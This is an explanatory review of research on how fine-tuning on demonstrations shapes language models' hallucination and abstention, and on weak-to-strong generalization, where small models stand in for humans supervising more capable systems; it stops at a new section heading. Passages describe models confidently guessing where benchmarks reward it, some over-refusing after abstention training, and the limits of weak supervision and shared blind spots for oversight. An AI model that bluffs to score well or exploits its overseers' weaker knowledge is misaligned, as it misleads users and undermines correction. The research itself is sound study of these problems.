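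Suppose someone asks when a small museum opened, and a writer who knows answers without hedging that it opened in 1974. A model that can only narrow the date to 20 equally likely years gives each a probability of 5%, then states whichever year it draws without hedging either. Its token probabilities are well calibrated, since each year is right 5% of the time, but its stated confidence is badly calibrated because the wording comes from someone who was sure.

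The same argument applies to asking for help. A person with good common sense rarely needs to ask an obvious question, so the clone rarely asks one either, even when it lacks the answer. Gao adds that the clone may lack a skill rather than a fact. An agent that is worse at mental arithmetic than its demonstrator will use a calculator too rarely, even though both have seen the same numbers. Nothing in the clone's behaviour shows what information it was missing.

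If the model knows more than the demonstrator, the clone makes the opposite error. It gathers information it doesn't need, then ignores it and decides as badly as the demonstrator did. Gao considers this wasteful but less dangerous.

John Schulman of OpenAI applied the idea to SFT in his 2023 talk, The Decoder reports. If a model already knows that *Star Wars* is science fiction, training it to name the film's genre teaches it to give answers it knows. But if it has never come across *Solo*, training it to name the spin-off film about Han Solo teaches it to answer without knowing.

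Writers can't easily avoid giving answers the model doesn't know, because they can't tell which ones those are. OpenAssistant's volunteers were supposed to say when something was unverified, but those notes record only the writer's own doubts. The same correct answer can be harmless for one model but contain facts that another hasn't learned. Schulman expected the problem to be common when a small model learns from a larger one's answers, as Stanford's Alpaca did, and predicted that such models would make things up more often.

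### Copying ChatGPT's tone

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) did roughly this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and two LLaMA models on about 87,000 ChatGPT conversations and answers that people had posted online or gathered for research. Crowdworkers compared the models' answers to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's, and rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal or better.

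GPT-4 judged that 57% of LLaMA's outputs had an authoritative tone before fine-tuning and 98% to 99% did afterwards, the same as ChatGPT's. The smallest amount of data tested, 20 million tokens, was enough to produce this change and left little room for more data to increase it. Accuracy on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, fell.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After ChatGPT conversations | After short factual questions |
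|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | 17% | 10% | 22% |
| LLaMA, 13 billion parameters | 20% | 15% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, for comparison | 31% | – | – |

One of the imitation models structured its explanation of a reinforcement learning method as ChatGPT did, with an opening paragraph, a list of differences and a summary, but the explanation was completely wrong. The researchers warn that raters without expertise or much time can miss such errors. GPT-4's ratings of the answers showed the same trends.

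The fall in accuracy is weaker evidence than the change in tone. Gudibande and colleagues attribute the fall to a mismatch between chatty training data and a benchmark that expects short answers. The last column supports this explanation, because scores rose when the models were trained on about 6,000 question-and-answer pairs that ChatGPT had written in the style of the benchmark. With so few examples, the models probably learned more about retrieving what they already knew than about new facts. The experiment shows that the style transferred and that broad imitation brought no gain in knowledge. It doesn't isolate the effect of unfamiliar answers, because the researchers didn't sort the examples by what LLaMA knew.

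### What the model falls back on

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, sorted trivia questions by how unfamiliar they were to the pretrained Llama 2 7B. To measure this, they showed the model a few sample questions with answers, had it answer each new question 12 times and counted the wrong answers.

Their hypothesis begins with the training loss. On a familiar example, the model already associates the question with the answer, so it can lower the loss by using that association. On an unfamiliar one it has no such association, but it can still lower the loss by learning what sort of answer these questions get. The best it can do without using the question's content is a single distribution for all of them:

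$$P_{\text{unf}}=\arg\min_{P}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{unfamiliar}}-\log P(y_i),$$

where $y_i$ is the training answer to question $i$. The solution simply matches how often each answer occurs among the unfamiliar examples. Kang and colleagues call it an intelligent "blind guess", and predict that the model will fall back on it when a user asks something unfamiliar.

They first checked this on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with options A to D. They trained one model on data in which the answers to both familiar and unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over the four letters. They trained another on data in which the answers to unfamiliar questions were split evenly between B and C. Both models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions moved towards 25% for each letter, and the second's moved towards 50% each for B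 and C.

The more revealing comparison used TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short written answers. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned three models on the same questions but labelled them differently:

- The first model saw the correct answer to every question.
- The second saw correct answers to familiar questions and "I don't know" for unfamiliar ones.
- The third saw just as many "I don't know" labels, but placed at random.

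As the test questions became less familiar, the first model, whose training data contained no errors, gave more wrong answers, and the second replied "I don't know" more often. The third said "I don't know" about equally often whether or not the question was familiar.

What a model learns from "I don't know" labels depends on which questions receive them. Suppose 400 of 1,000 training questions are unfamiliar to the model, and there are 400 such labels. If they all go to the unfamiliar questions, a perfect clone can link the phrase to its own lack of an answer. If they are assigned at random, about 160 land on unfamiliar questions and 240 on familiar ones. The phrase then appears in about 40% of cases in both groups, so a clone that samples its answers learns only how often to abstain. OpenAssistant's compulsory warnings on medical answers have a similar weakness, since they depend on the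 topic and not on what the model knows.

Sampling at a low temperature might partly correct the randomly labelled model, because it favours the most likely reply. On an unfamiliar question, the model's guesses would probably scatter over many names, leaving "I don't know" as the most likely single reply at 40%. On a familiar question, the right answer would be most likely, at 60%. Kang and colleagues examined sampled answers, so their result doesn't show whether low temperature would help.

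### When answering pays

Gao and Schulman both looked to reinforcement learning for a remedy. Schulman thought that imitation can teach a model how to express doubt, but that the model needs rewards to learn when to express it. Gao argued that an overconfident agent earns less reward, so training on rewards should push it towards calibration, though a badly designed reward can have other, less predictable effects.

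How much depends on the reward is clear from another experiment by Kang and colleagues. A correct answer earned +2 and a wrong one −3, and only the reward for abstaining varied. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, answering earns on average

$$2p-3(1-p)=5p-3.$$

When abstaining earned 0, answering was better only if $5p-3>0$, that is, if the model was more than 60% likely to be right. When abstaining lost 3 points, the same as a wrong answer, answering was better whenever $p$ was above zero and equally good at zero. A random guess among four options is right 25% of the time and earns −1.75 on average, which is better than abstaining for −3 but worse than abstaining for 0.

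The trained models behaved as the arithmetic predicts. Models that lost 3 points for abstaining increasingly guessed at random, while models that lost nothing increasingly abstained, in both cases on unfamiliar questions. The demonstrations alone could not have produced this difference.

Longer answers are harder to reward because a person or a model has to check every claim. Developers often train a reward model to do this, but some claims will be unfamiliar to the reward model too. If most of the unfamiliar claims in its training data happen to be true, it will learn to rate unfamiliar claims as true, and will then reward the chat model for making things up.

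Kang and colleagues therefore trained a reward model they call conservative. They had Llama 2 7B write biographies and plot summaries, scored them with an automatic fact-checker, and trained the reward model on the scored texts. The reward model started from the same pretrained model that wrote the texts, so the same topics were unfamiliar to both. Texts on those topics were mostly wrong and scored low, so the reward model learned to give low scores by default when a topic was unfamiliar. They trained the comparison reward model on texts by GPT-3.5, a stronger writer.

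| Training of the chat model | True facts in biographies | True facts in plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on reference texts | 47% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning, reward model trained on GPT-3.5's texts | 53% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning, conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

The model in the last row stated at least as many true facts as the SFT model and far fewer false ones, so it did not improve its score just by writing less. The weaker writer's texts were more useful here because their mistakes showed the limits of the model's knowledge. The experiments cover one pretrained model, and Kang and colleagues say that their account fits entirely unfamiliar questions better than the many questions whose answers a model partly knows.

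### New facts, learned late

Unfamiliar examples can also damage a model's answers to questions it used to get right. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, studied this with Google's PaLM 2-S and short factual questions about people, places and works. ("Hallucination" is the usual name for a plausible but false statement by a language model.)

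They had the pretrained model answer each question 170 times, using ten different sets of sample questions. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never produced the right answer, and 36% of the facts were unknown. They divided the rest by how often the model's most likely answer was right. Then they fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size from each class. The table gives accuracy on new test questions, both when training stopped at the best point and after 50 passes through the data.

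| Facts in the training set | All test questions, stopped early | All test questions, 50 passes | Best-known facts, stopped early | Best-known facts, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right before | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Sometimes right | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Right only in random samples | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

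The harm comes late because the model learns unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. At the early stopping point, usually after five to ten passes, it had learned most of the known examples in mixed training sets but few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown examples at that point made almost no difference. After 50 passes, the model had learned all the examples, and the unknown ones had become harmful.

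Gekhman and colleagues fitted a straight line to all their runs:

$$\text{accuracy}=36.9+7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N}-8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N},$$

where $N$ is the size of the training set and the other two symbols count the examples the model has learned so far. If half the examples are unknown and the model learns them all, the line predicts a loss of about four points. In the actual runs with such a mixture, accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.8%. The pattern also held for types of question that were absent from training. Learning where unknown places are located made the model worse at saying who founded an organisation, for example. The researchers take this as a sign that it had learned a general habit of giving ungrounded answers.

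Another experiment replaced the unknown answers in this mixture with "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Because it abstained on the rest, it answered only about 36% of all the test questions correctly. Its accuracy on the questions it answered did not fall with longer training.

| Training, stopped early | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
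|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers throughout | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| "I don't know" for unknown facts | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |

The relabelled model gave less than half as many wrong answers as the model that always answers, but its accuracy was nearly seven percentage points lower. Under Kang and colleagues' more lenient scoring scheme, it would average +0.05 per question and the other model −0.85.

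### A habit of guessing, or interference?

Schulman's explanation predicts that a model will guess when it doesn't know the answer, but it does not obviously predict the fall in accuracy on the best-known facts from 95.6% to 55.8%. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) propose that this loss instead occurs because new facts overwrite similar old ones.

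Researchers taught a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters which countries invented places were in. Some places had names such as "Bergadena", assembled from pieces of real city names, and others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". With a million new facts, the realistic names reduced the model's accuracy on real places it had known by 39 points, and the identifiers reduced it by at most four. Names that mixed both styles had effects in between. If a habit of guessing had caused the loss, the realistic names and the identifiers should have had about the same effect, because the model could not have known the answers in either case.

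This experiment is good evidence about forgetting, but it tested the model only on facts it had known before. A model that had learned to guess when it doesn't know the answer could still pass. The experiment therefore doesn't refute the claim that unfamiliar examples teach a model to guess on unfamiliar questions, which is what Kang and colleagues measured. Both effects can occur together, and replacing unknown answers with "I don't know" removes the cause of each.

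The two explanations suggest different remedies. Kaplan and colleagues reduced forgetting from about 15 points to two with self-distillation, which penalises the model during training when its predictions differ from those of an earlier, frozen copy. The model still learned nearly all the new facts. When they updated only the attention layers, the parts of the network that pass information between words, the model forgot little and learned the question format, but it learned only 1% of the new facts. Both remedies also worked on 15,000 Alpaca examples. Neither is designed to teach the model to say that it doesn't know.

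### Cutting answers down to what the model knows

Long chat answers mix claims the model knows with claims it doesn't, so replacing a whole answer with "I don't know" would also discard the known claims. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) took 3,468 English prompts and answers from OpenAssistant and rewrote the answers. A stronger model split each answer into claims and wrote five questions about every factual claim, and the pretrained Qwen 3 4B answered each question twice. A claim counted as known if answers to at least two questions supported it and answers to no more than two questions contradicted it. The stronger model then removed the unknown claims, or replaced the whole answer with a refusal if too little remained.

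About 79% of the factual claims passed, so roughly a fifth of what the volunteers wrote was unfamiliar to this model. Becker and colleagues fine-tuned one copy on the original answers and another on the rewritten ones, then asked each for biographies of 500 people. Wikipedia supported 36% of the first copy's claims and 56% of the second's. Refusals rose from 4 to 252, and the number of supported claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561. By these figures, training on the rewritten answers cut the number of true claims by about half and the number of false ones by over three-quarters, from about 9,000 to 2,000.

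*FLAME* proposes training on the model's own answers, but the method brought no improvement in this test. Those answers can also contain guesses, and training on them may reinforce guessing.

In another experiment, Becker and colleagues kept the same prompts and 302 refusals in the training set and varied only the share of known claims in the other answers.

| Known share of factual claims in training | Refusals among 500 biographies | Supported claims in the biographies |
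|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |

This result resembles the TriviaQA comparison. The same refusals taught the model to refuse when the other answers stayed within its knowledge, but taught it almost nothing when half the factual claims in those answers were unfamiliar to it. A moderate share of unfamiliar claims was about as bad as having only unfamiliar claims, which suggests that diluting specialist answers with easy ones may not help much. However, the answers limited to known claims also contained more claims on average, and the researchers did not control for this difference.

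The model trained on rewritten answers sometimes refused for no good reason. On a test that mixes ordinary questions with questions about things that don't exist, it refused 79% of the latter, compared with 51% for the ordinary SFT model, but a larger share of its refusals were mistaken. It also refused 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, most of them requests for creative writing.

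The procedure takes a lot of work, and each new base model needs its own rewritten data. *PRISM* (2026) lists approaches that take less work, including filtering out whole examples that are unfamiliar to the model and training on softened probabilities instead of a single right answer.

Later stages of training can also teach a model to abstain. Becker and colleagues tested the public versions of OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, on the same biographies. It refused 9 of the 500 after SFT, 200 after training on comparisons between answers, and 229 after reinforcement learning. The share of its claims that were supported rose from 31% to 46% and then to 52%.

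### Tests that reward guessing

Models still guess, even if developers know how to make them abstain. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, blame the tests that developers use to judge and choose models.

Their argument starts with pretraining, where some falsehoods arise even if every training text is true. A birthday follows no pattern, so a model can't work it out from other facts. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that a calibrated pretrained model's error rate on such facts will be at least about the share of them that appear only once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of all birthdays wrong. Adding examples of "I don't know" to the training text doesn't remove this limit.

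Later training could correct the habit, but most tests give no credit for admitting ignorance. An earlier version of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) examined ten popular benchmarks. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at best.

Accuracy scoring gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Multiplying those scores by five and subtracting three gives +2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong answer or an abstention, which is the scheme under which Kang and colleagues' models learned to guess. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it got over three-quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

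Kalai and colleagues tested the incentive on four leading models from late 2025, using a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the answers inconsistent. The error rates below are calculated from their published scores.

| Model | Right, without and with the safeguard | Wrong, without and with the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
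| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The safeguard prevented 30 wrong answers from GPT-5 for every 7 right ones it lost, but a developer who looks only at accuracy would still reject it because it reduces the number of right answers.

The proposed solution is to state the scoring in the question. If a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $L$ points, answering pays when the probability of being right exceeds

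$$t=\frac{L}{1+L}.$$

Kang and colleagues' more lenient scheme corresponds to $L=1.5$, which again gives 60%. With the rules stated, the safeguard improved all four models' scores at every penalty, including zero, where the model used its two attempts to choose the better answer instead of abstaining. The models abstained more when the stated penalty was higher, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering.

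These results show that whether a safeguard looks worthwhile depends on the scoring rule. Incentives make it plausible that such scores have shaped the models developers release, but the results don't measure how much. Stated penalties also suit tests better than ordinary use because, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, users rarely say how sure they want a model to be before it answers.

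## A strong model trained on a weak model's labels

A demonstrator can also know less than the model that learns from it. Gao argued that a clone in this position would ignore its own knowledge and decide as badly as the demonstrator. He later joined a team at OpenAI that tested how far real models behave this way. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), the team fine-tuned large language models on the answers of much smaller ones. The small models stood in for people who may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

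The team fine-tuned a small pretrained model, the supervisor, on half of a data set with correct labels. The supervisor then labelled the other half, making some mistakes, and the team trained a large pretrained model, the student, on those labels. To see how well the large model could do, the team also trained a copy of it on correct labels. That copy's accuracy is called the ceiling.

The main measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

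$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student's accuracy}-\text{supervisor's accuracy}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{supervisor's accuracy}}.$$

A student that copies its supervisor perfectly has a PGR of 0, and one that reaches its ceiling has a PGR of 1. In a side experiment with photographs, the supervisor was right 56.6% of the time and the student 64.2%, with a ceiling of 74.9%. The student's PGR was therefore $7.6/18.3$, or 42%. A second student was right only 60.7% of the time, but its PGR was higher, at 58%, because its ceiling was only 63.7%.

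### Language tasks, chess puzzles and reward models

The main experiments used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family. The largest took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest.

| Task | PGR after ordinary fine-tuning | Effect of a larger student on PGR |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Rose |
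| Finding the best move in chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when the two models were close in size | Fell |
| Predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Roughly constant |

Students beat their supervisors in nearly every setting, so Gao's prediction was too pessimistic for these models. But the weakest results came from reward modelling, the third task and the closest of the three to how developers train chat models. In chess, training on labels from very weak supervisors made some students solve fewer puzzles than the same model did without fine-tuning.

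Chess results improved when the team used a series of increasingly large models, with each one labelling puzzles for the next. This helped only slightly on the language questions and not at all on reward modelling. Extra training on the text of the conversations, without the preference labels, raised PGR on reward modelling by 10 to 20 points.

### How much the students copied

With unlimited data, the student should learn to copy its supervisor perfectly, which gives a PGR of zero. Because there is only one supervisor, the student can't cancel out the supervisor's mistakes by majority vote, as the chess models did at low temperature. Any gain over the supervisor has to come from imitating it imperfectly.

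Burns and colleagues measured how often the student and its supervisor gave the same answer. After ordinary fine-tuning, this agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which can happen only if the student repeats some of the supervisor's mistakes. Suppose a supervisor is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions, and its student is right on 75% and agrees with the supervisor on 80%. The student must then be repeating the supervisor's mistake on 17.5% of all questions, more than half of the 30% that the supervisor gets wrong.

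Larger students shared fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to learn them. The researchers suggest that pretrained models have trouble fitting another model's errors when data are limited.

Longer training led to more copying. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had seen all the data once. It can't have been memorising individual examples by then, so it was probably learning the supervisor's habits. Stopping when accuracy peaked would have raised PGR by about 5 points on reward modelling and 15 on the language questions, but identifying the peak requires correct labels.

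*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) gives a mathematical account of this rise and fall. Its artificial data contain easy and hard clues, which the paper compares to a dog's face and its tail. The supervisor can use only the easy clues, so it guesses when an example has only hard ones. When an example has both kinds, the supervisor usually labels it correctly, and the student can learn the hard clues from these examples. The student can then get examples with only hard clues right, even where the supervisor's label is wrong. Oh and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the student's error can fall almost to zero while it still disagrees with some of its training labels. When they kept training until the student fitted every label, its error returned to nearly the supervisor's level.

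### Letting the student keep its own answer

To reduce copying, Burns and colleagues added a confidence loss, which partly replaces the supervisor's label with the student's current answer:

$$L=\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),\;(1-\alpha)\,f_w(x)+\alpha\,\hat f(x)\big).$$

For a yes-or-no question $x$, $f(x)$ is the student's probability of "yes" and $f_w(x)$ is the supervisor's. The term $\hat f(x)$ is 1 if the student's probability is above a threshold and 0 if it is below. The cross-entropy, CE, is smallest when the student's probability equals the target, which is the term after the comma. The weight $\alpha$ starts at zero, so the student first learns the task from the supervisor. Over the first fifth of training, $\alpha$ rises to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

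Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 20% and the student gives it 90%. Ordinary fine-tuning would pull the student towards 20%. With $\alpha$ at 0.75, the target is $0.25\times0.2+0.75=0.80$, so the student can keep its answer.

This raised the median PGR on the language questions from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. The student agreed with the supervisor less often, mainly because it repeated fewer of the supervisor's mistakes.

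The same arithmetic can reinforce an error. A student that gives "yes" only 55% gets the same target of 80%, assuming a threshold near 50%, so training makes it more confident without new evidence. Even if the supervisor is certain that the answer is "no", the target is still 75%. Once $\alpha$ has reached its full value, the supervisor's label on a question can't by itself overturn the student's answer. If the student leans towards a popular misconception after pretraining and the supervisor is right, the confidence loss strengthens the misconception unless other examples correct it.

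The results are consistent with this danger. The confidence loss did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning when the student was not much larger than the supervisor, and so had less knowledge beyond the supervisor's to protect. It also failed to help, or did harm, on some data sets where larger models do worse even when trained on correct labels.

The threshold also limits where the method can be used. The program sets it so that half the answers in each batch count as "yes", which requires knowing the right proportion in advance. Burns and colleagues consider this practical only for questions with a few possible answers.

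### Which errors get through

According to theorists, the student inherits the parts of the supervisor's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. For example, a student that predicts house prices from floor area alone will learn to overprice large houses if its supervisor does. But if the supervisor overprices houses with red doors, and door colour is unrelated to size, that error averages out.

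Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work out what this means for choosing a supervisor. For a student that finds the best fit it can represent, the average squared errors are

$$\text{supervisor}=E_{\text{in}}+E_{\text{out}},\qquad \text{student}=A+E_{\text{in}}.$$

$E_{\text{in}}$ is the part of the supervisor's error that the student can represent, and $E_{\text{out}}$ is the part it can't. $A$ is the error the student would have even with correct labels.

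They give an example of two worlds in which $A$ is 2 and the supervisors have a total error of 5, made up of a part of size 4 and a part of size 1. In one world the student can't represent the larger part, so its error is $2+1=3$, which is lower than the supervisors' error. In the other world it can represent the larger part, so its error is $2+4=6$, which is higher than the supervisors' error.

It follows that the most accurate supervisor may not be the most useful. In another of their examples, one supervisor has an error of 2, and the student can represent half of it. A second has an error of 4, but the student can't represent any of it. The second supervisor's student does as well as one trained on correct labels, while the first supervisor's student has an error 1 higher.

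Burns and colleagues had seen a similar effect when they compared equally accurate sets of labels. The student became much more accurate than its labels when the errors were random. When the researchers built the supervisor from a subset of the student's own features, so that the student could reproduce its errors exactly, the student hardly improved on the supervisor.

Burns and colleagues found that larger students copy their supervisors less, although a simple reading of the theory predicts that they should copy more because they can represent more. This is probably because copying depends on how readily a student learns something in limited training, and a large pretrained model may learn the task more readily than the supervisor's quirks. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) suggests that differences in what the two models already know explain how a student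 with 60% accuracy can reach 75% by learning from a teacher with 70%. If the two made their mistakes independently, at least one of them would be right on 88% of questions, which leaves plenty of room for improvement.

### Why choosing a supervisor takes some correct labels

Since $E_{\text{in}}$ depends on the correct answers, a developer can't calculate it from the supervisors' answers alone. Li and Cai prove this with two situations that differ only in the correct answers. The questions, the two supervisors, their answers and the trained students are the same. Training a student on supervisor 1 raises the error from 3.25 to 4.25 in the first situation and lowers it from 11.25 to 8.25 in the second. The best mixture also changes, from five parts of supervisor 1 and three of supervisor 2 to the reverse.

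Collecting more unlabelled questions doesn't help distinguish these situations. Neither does measuring agreement between supervisors, which REALM uses to rate annotators, because the supervisors agree and disagree on exactly the same questions in both. In one of the two situations, any rule that doesn't use correct labels will be wrong at least half the time about whether training helps.

A modest number of correct labels can be enough to choose a good mixture of supervisors. With $m$ supervisors and $n$ correct labels, the expected extra error from choosing an imperfect mixture is at most proportional to $(m-1)/n$, however large the student is. In the simplest version of the result, choosing a mixture of five supervisors with 100 correct labels adds at most 4% of the labels' mean square to the expected error.

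The proofs cover squared error and students whose predictions depend linearly on their training labels, but a fully fine-tuned language model's predictions lack that linear dependence. All the experiments are synthetic. In one, the correlation between supervisors' accuracy and their value to the student was 0.70 when the supervisors' errors had no particular structure and 0.34 when they did. Li and Cai leave open how often real supervisors' errors are structured.

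### Selecting the labels to trust

A developer with one supervisor can still choose which of its labels to train on. Burns and colleagues kept only the 5% to 20% of labels that the supervisor was most confident about. This helped when about 60% of the supervisor's labels were right, but not when 70% to 80% were.

*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) uses the supervisor's internal activity instead of its stated answer. A small network learns to predict whether an answer is correct, using the activity in the supervisor's last layer at the end of that answer. It is trained on questions with known answers, which can come from a different benchmark. The network then scores the supervisor's answers to new questions, and the student trains on the highest-scoring ones. The table compares students trained on equal numbers of examples.

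| Task, with supervisor and student | Supervisor | Student before training | Random weak labels | Trusted weak labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, Qwen3 0.6B to 14B | 52.6% | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| General knowledge, OLMo 2 1B to 13B | 43.1% | 73.8% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Competition mathematics, Qwen3 1.7B to 8B | 4.3% | 18.9% | 26.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
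| Chess puzzles, Qwen3 0.6B to 14B | 6.9% | 0% | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |
| Chess puzzles, OLMo 2 1B to 13B | 28.5% | 0% | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% |

The second row also shows a weakness of PGR, which can be high even when training adds little. Before any training, the OLMo student was already 81% of the way from the supervisor's accuracy to the ceiling. Training on random weak labels brought the PGR to 83% but added less than one point of accuracy. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore measure progress from the untrained student. By that measure, random weak labels produced 12% of the improvement that correct labels did, and trusted weak labels produced 96%.

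With the small Qwen supervisor, about 98% of the trusted labels were right on general knowledge and 95% in chess. Surprisingly, training on the trusted chess labels worked better than training on fully correct ones. The filter tended to select easier puzzles, but this can't fully explain the result, because random weak labels on equally easy puzzles gave the largest student only 35.9%. Labelling the selected puzzles with the official solutions gave 43.6%, almost the same as the trusted labels. So most of the advantage came from which puzzles the filter selected. A little came from moves that the data set counts as wrong, many of which Stockfish rated above the official solution.

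A good student model can also supervise another model. When each Qwen model's filtered labels were used to train the next larger one, the largest solved 48.2% of the puzzles.

The method needs a set of correct answers in the same format, and it became less reliable when the format changed. It also reads a model's hidden layer, which a hired writer doesn't have. Uzunoğlu and colleagues leave noisy human labels to future work, so the method doesn't yet offer a way to sort the answers of human non-experts.

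### Labels from the model itself

If a model knows more than its human labellers, a developer might do without their labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, have a pretrained model label its own training data. Their program searches for the set of labels with the highest score

$$U=\alpha\sum_i\log P(y_i\mid x_i,\ \text{all the other labelled examples})-I,$$

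where $P$ is the pretrained model's probability for label $y_i$ on example $x_i$, and $\alpha$ is now the weight on the first term. That term is high when the labels follow a single rule, so that the model can predict each one from the rest. Labelling everything "true" would also make the labels predictable, so the program subtracts $I$, the number of contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum that are both marked true.

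The search starts from about eight random labels. It then adds or revises one label at a time, resolves any contradictions, and keeps every change that raises the score. It may also keep other changes, but this becomes less likely as the search goes on. The model is then fine-tuned on the resulting labels.

Llama 3 models trained this way did as well as models trained on correct labels at judging answers to TruthfulQA and solutions to school mathematics problems. The TruthfulQA result suggests that a model can sometimes label questions about common misconceptions correctly without human help. The method also beat training on crowdworkers' labels at judging which of two chat answers was more helpful and harmless.

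In one test, the human labellers clearly lacked the skill to do the task, which was to say which of two blog posts a man had written. Five annotators were right 60% of the time on test examples and 53.8% on the examples meant for the model to learn from. The model reached 80% accuracy with either its own labels or correct ones, and did worse when its prompt contained the human labels.

Wen and colleagues also trained a reward model on Claude 4 Sonnet's labels for 5,000 comparisons and used it to train a chat assistant. A separate Anthropic production reward model scored this assistant about as highly on average as one trained with human labels. The assistant scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding.

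The method fails when the desired rule isn't natural to the model. For example, when the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, the model did no better than chance.

The score does not measure whether the answers are true. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) treats this kind of coherence as a preference for answers that are likely together under the pretrained model, which helps to the extent that the pretrained model is a good guide to the task. A consistent misconception in the model would presumably score well too, much as the confidence loss can strengthen one.

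*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tests methods with the same aim on less idealised data. All the prompting and probing methods it studied did worse when the data had a prominent feature other than truth that the model could use instead. Many were also overconfident on questions about values. The paper concludes that earlier tests on idealised data may have been too optimistic, and warns that such failures can go unnoticed without correct labels.

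### Small models and human non-experts

Burns and colleagues acknowledge the main objection to their experiment: a small model's mistakes may be unlike a person's. Large models learn from vast amounts of human writing, so they are good at predicting what people will say, including their mistakes. They had no comparable training in predicting small models. A student might therefore copy a layperson's mistake about antibiotics much more easily than a small model's mistake, in which case the reported gains would overstate the gains from human supervision.

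To test an extreme case, the team made copying trivial by adding the supervisor's answer to the text of every question. The students then copied the supervisor almost perfectly, and average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary fine-tuning and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. Human labels are harder to copy than an answer printed in the question, but the result shows that the gains depend on copying being difficult.

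A related worry is that the students' pretraining data already included competent people's answers to similar questions. The experiment with photographs partly addresses this, because those students were pretrained without any labels and still recovered 42% and 58% of the gap.

Burns and colleagues suggest testing the first objection directly by having eight- or nine-year-olds supervise a strong model. Wen and colleagues' comparisons with human labels are a small step towards such a test. Their results favour the objection, since models trained on those labels did not make full use of their existing abilities. However, the blog test used only 48 human-labelled examples, and those labels were barely better than chance.

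Human demonstrators also write whole answers, while most of these experiments used a single label or chess move. In *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on weaker models' solutions to school mathematics problems, and it learned no mathematical reasoning from them. They also prove that, under their assumptions, training on weak answers leaves an error that can't be removed by adding data or by having the strong model rewrite the answers first.

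Weak answers did help in Uzunoğlu and colleagues' mathematics test, even when chosen at random. The student wrote its own solutions, and reinforcement learning rewarded those whose final answer matched the supervisor's. The comparison is loose because the models and problems were different, but a weak supervisor may harm a strong student less by marking its work than by writing solutions for it to imitate.

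## Medical answers written and checked by clinicians

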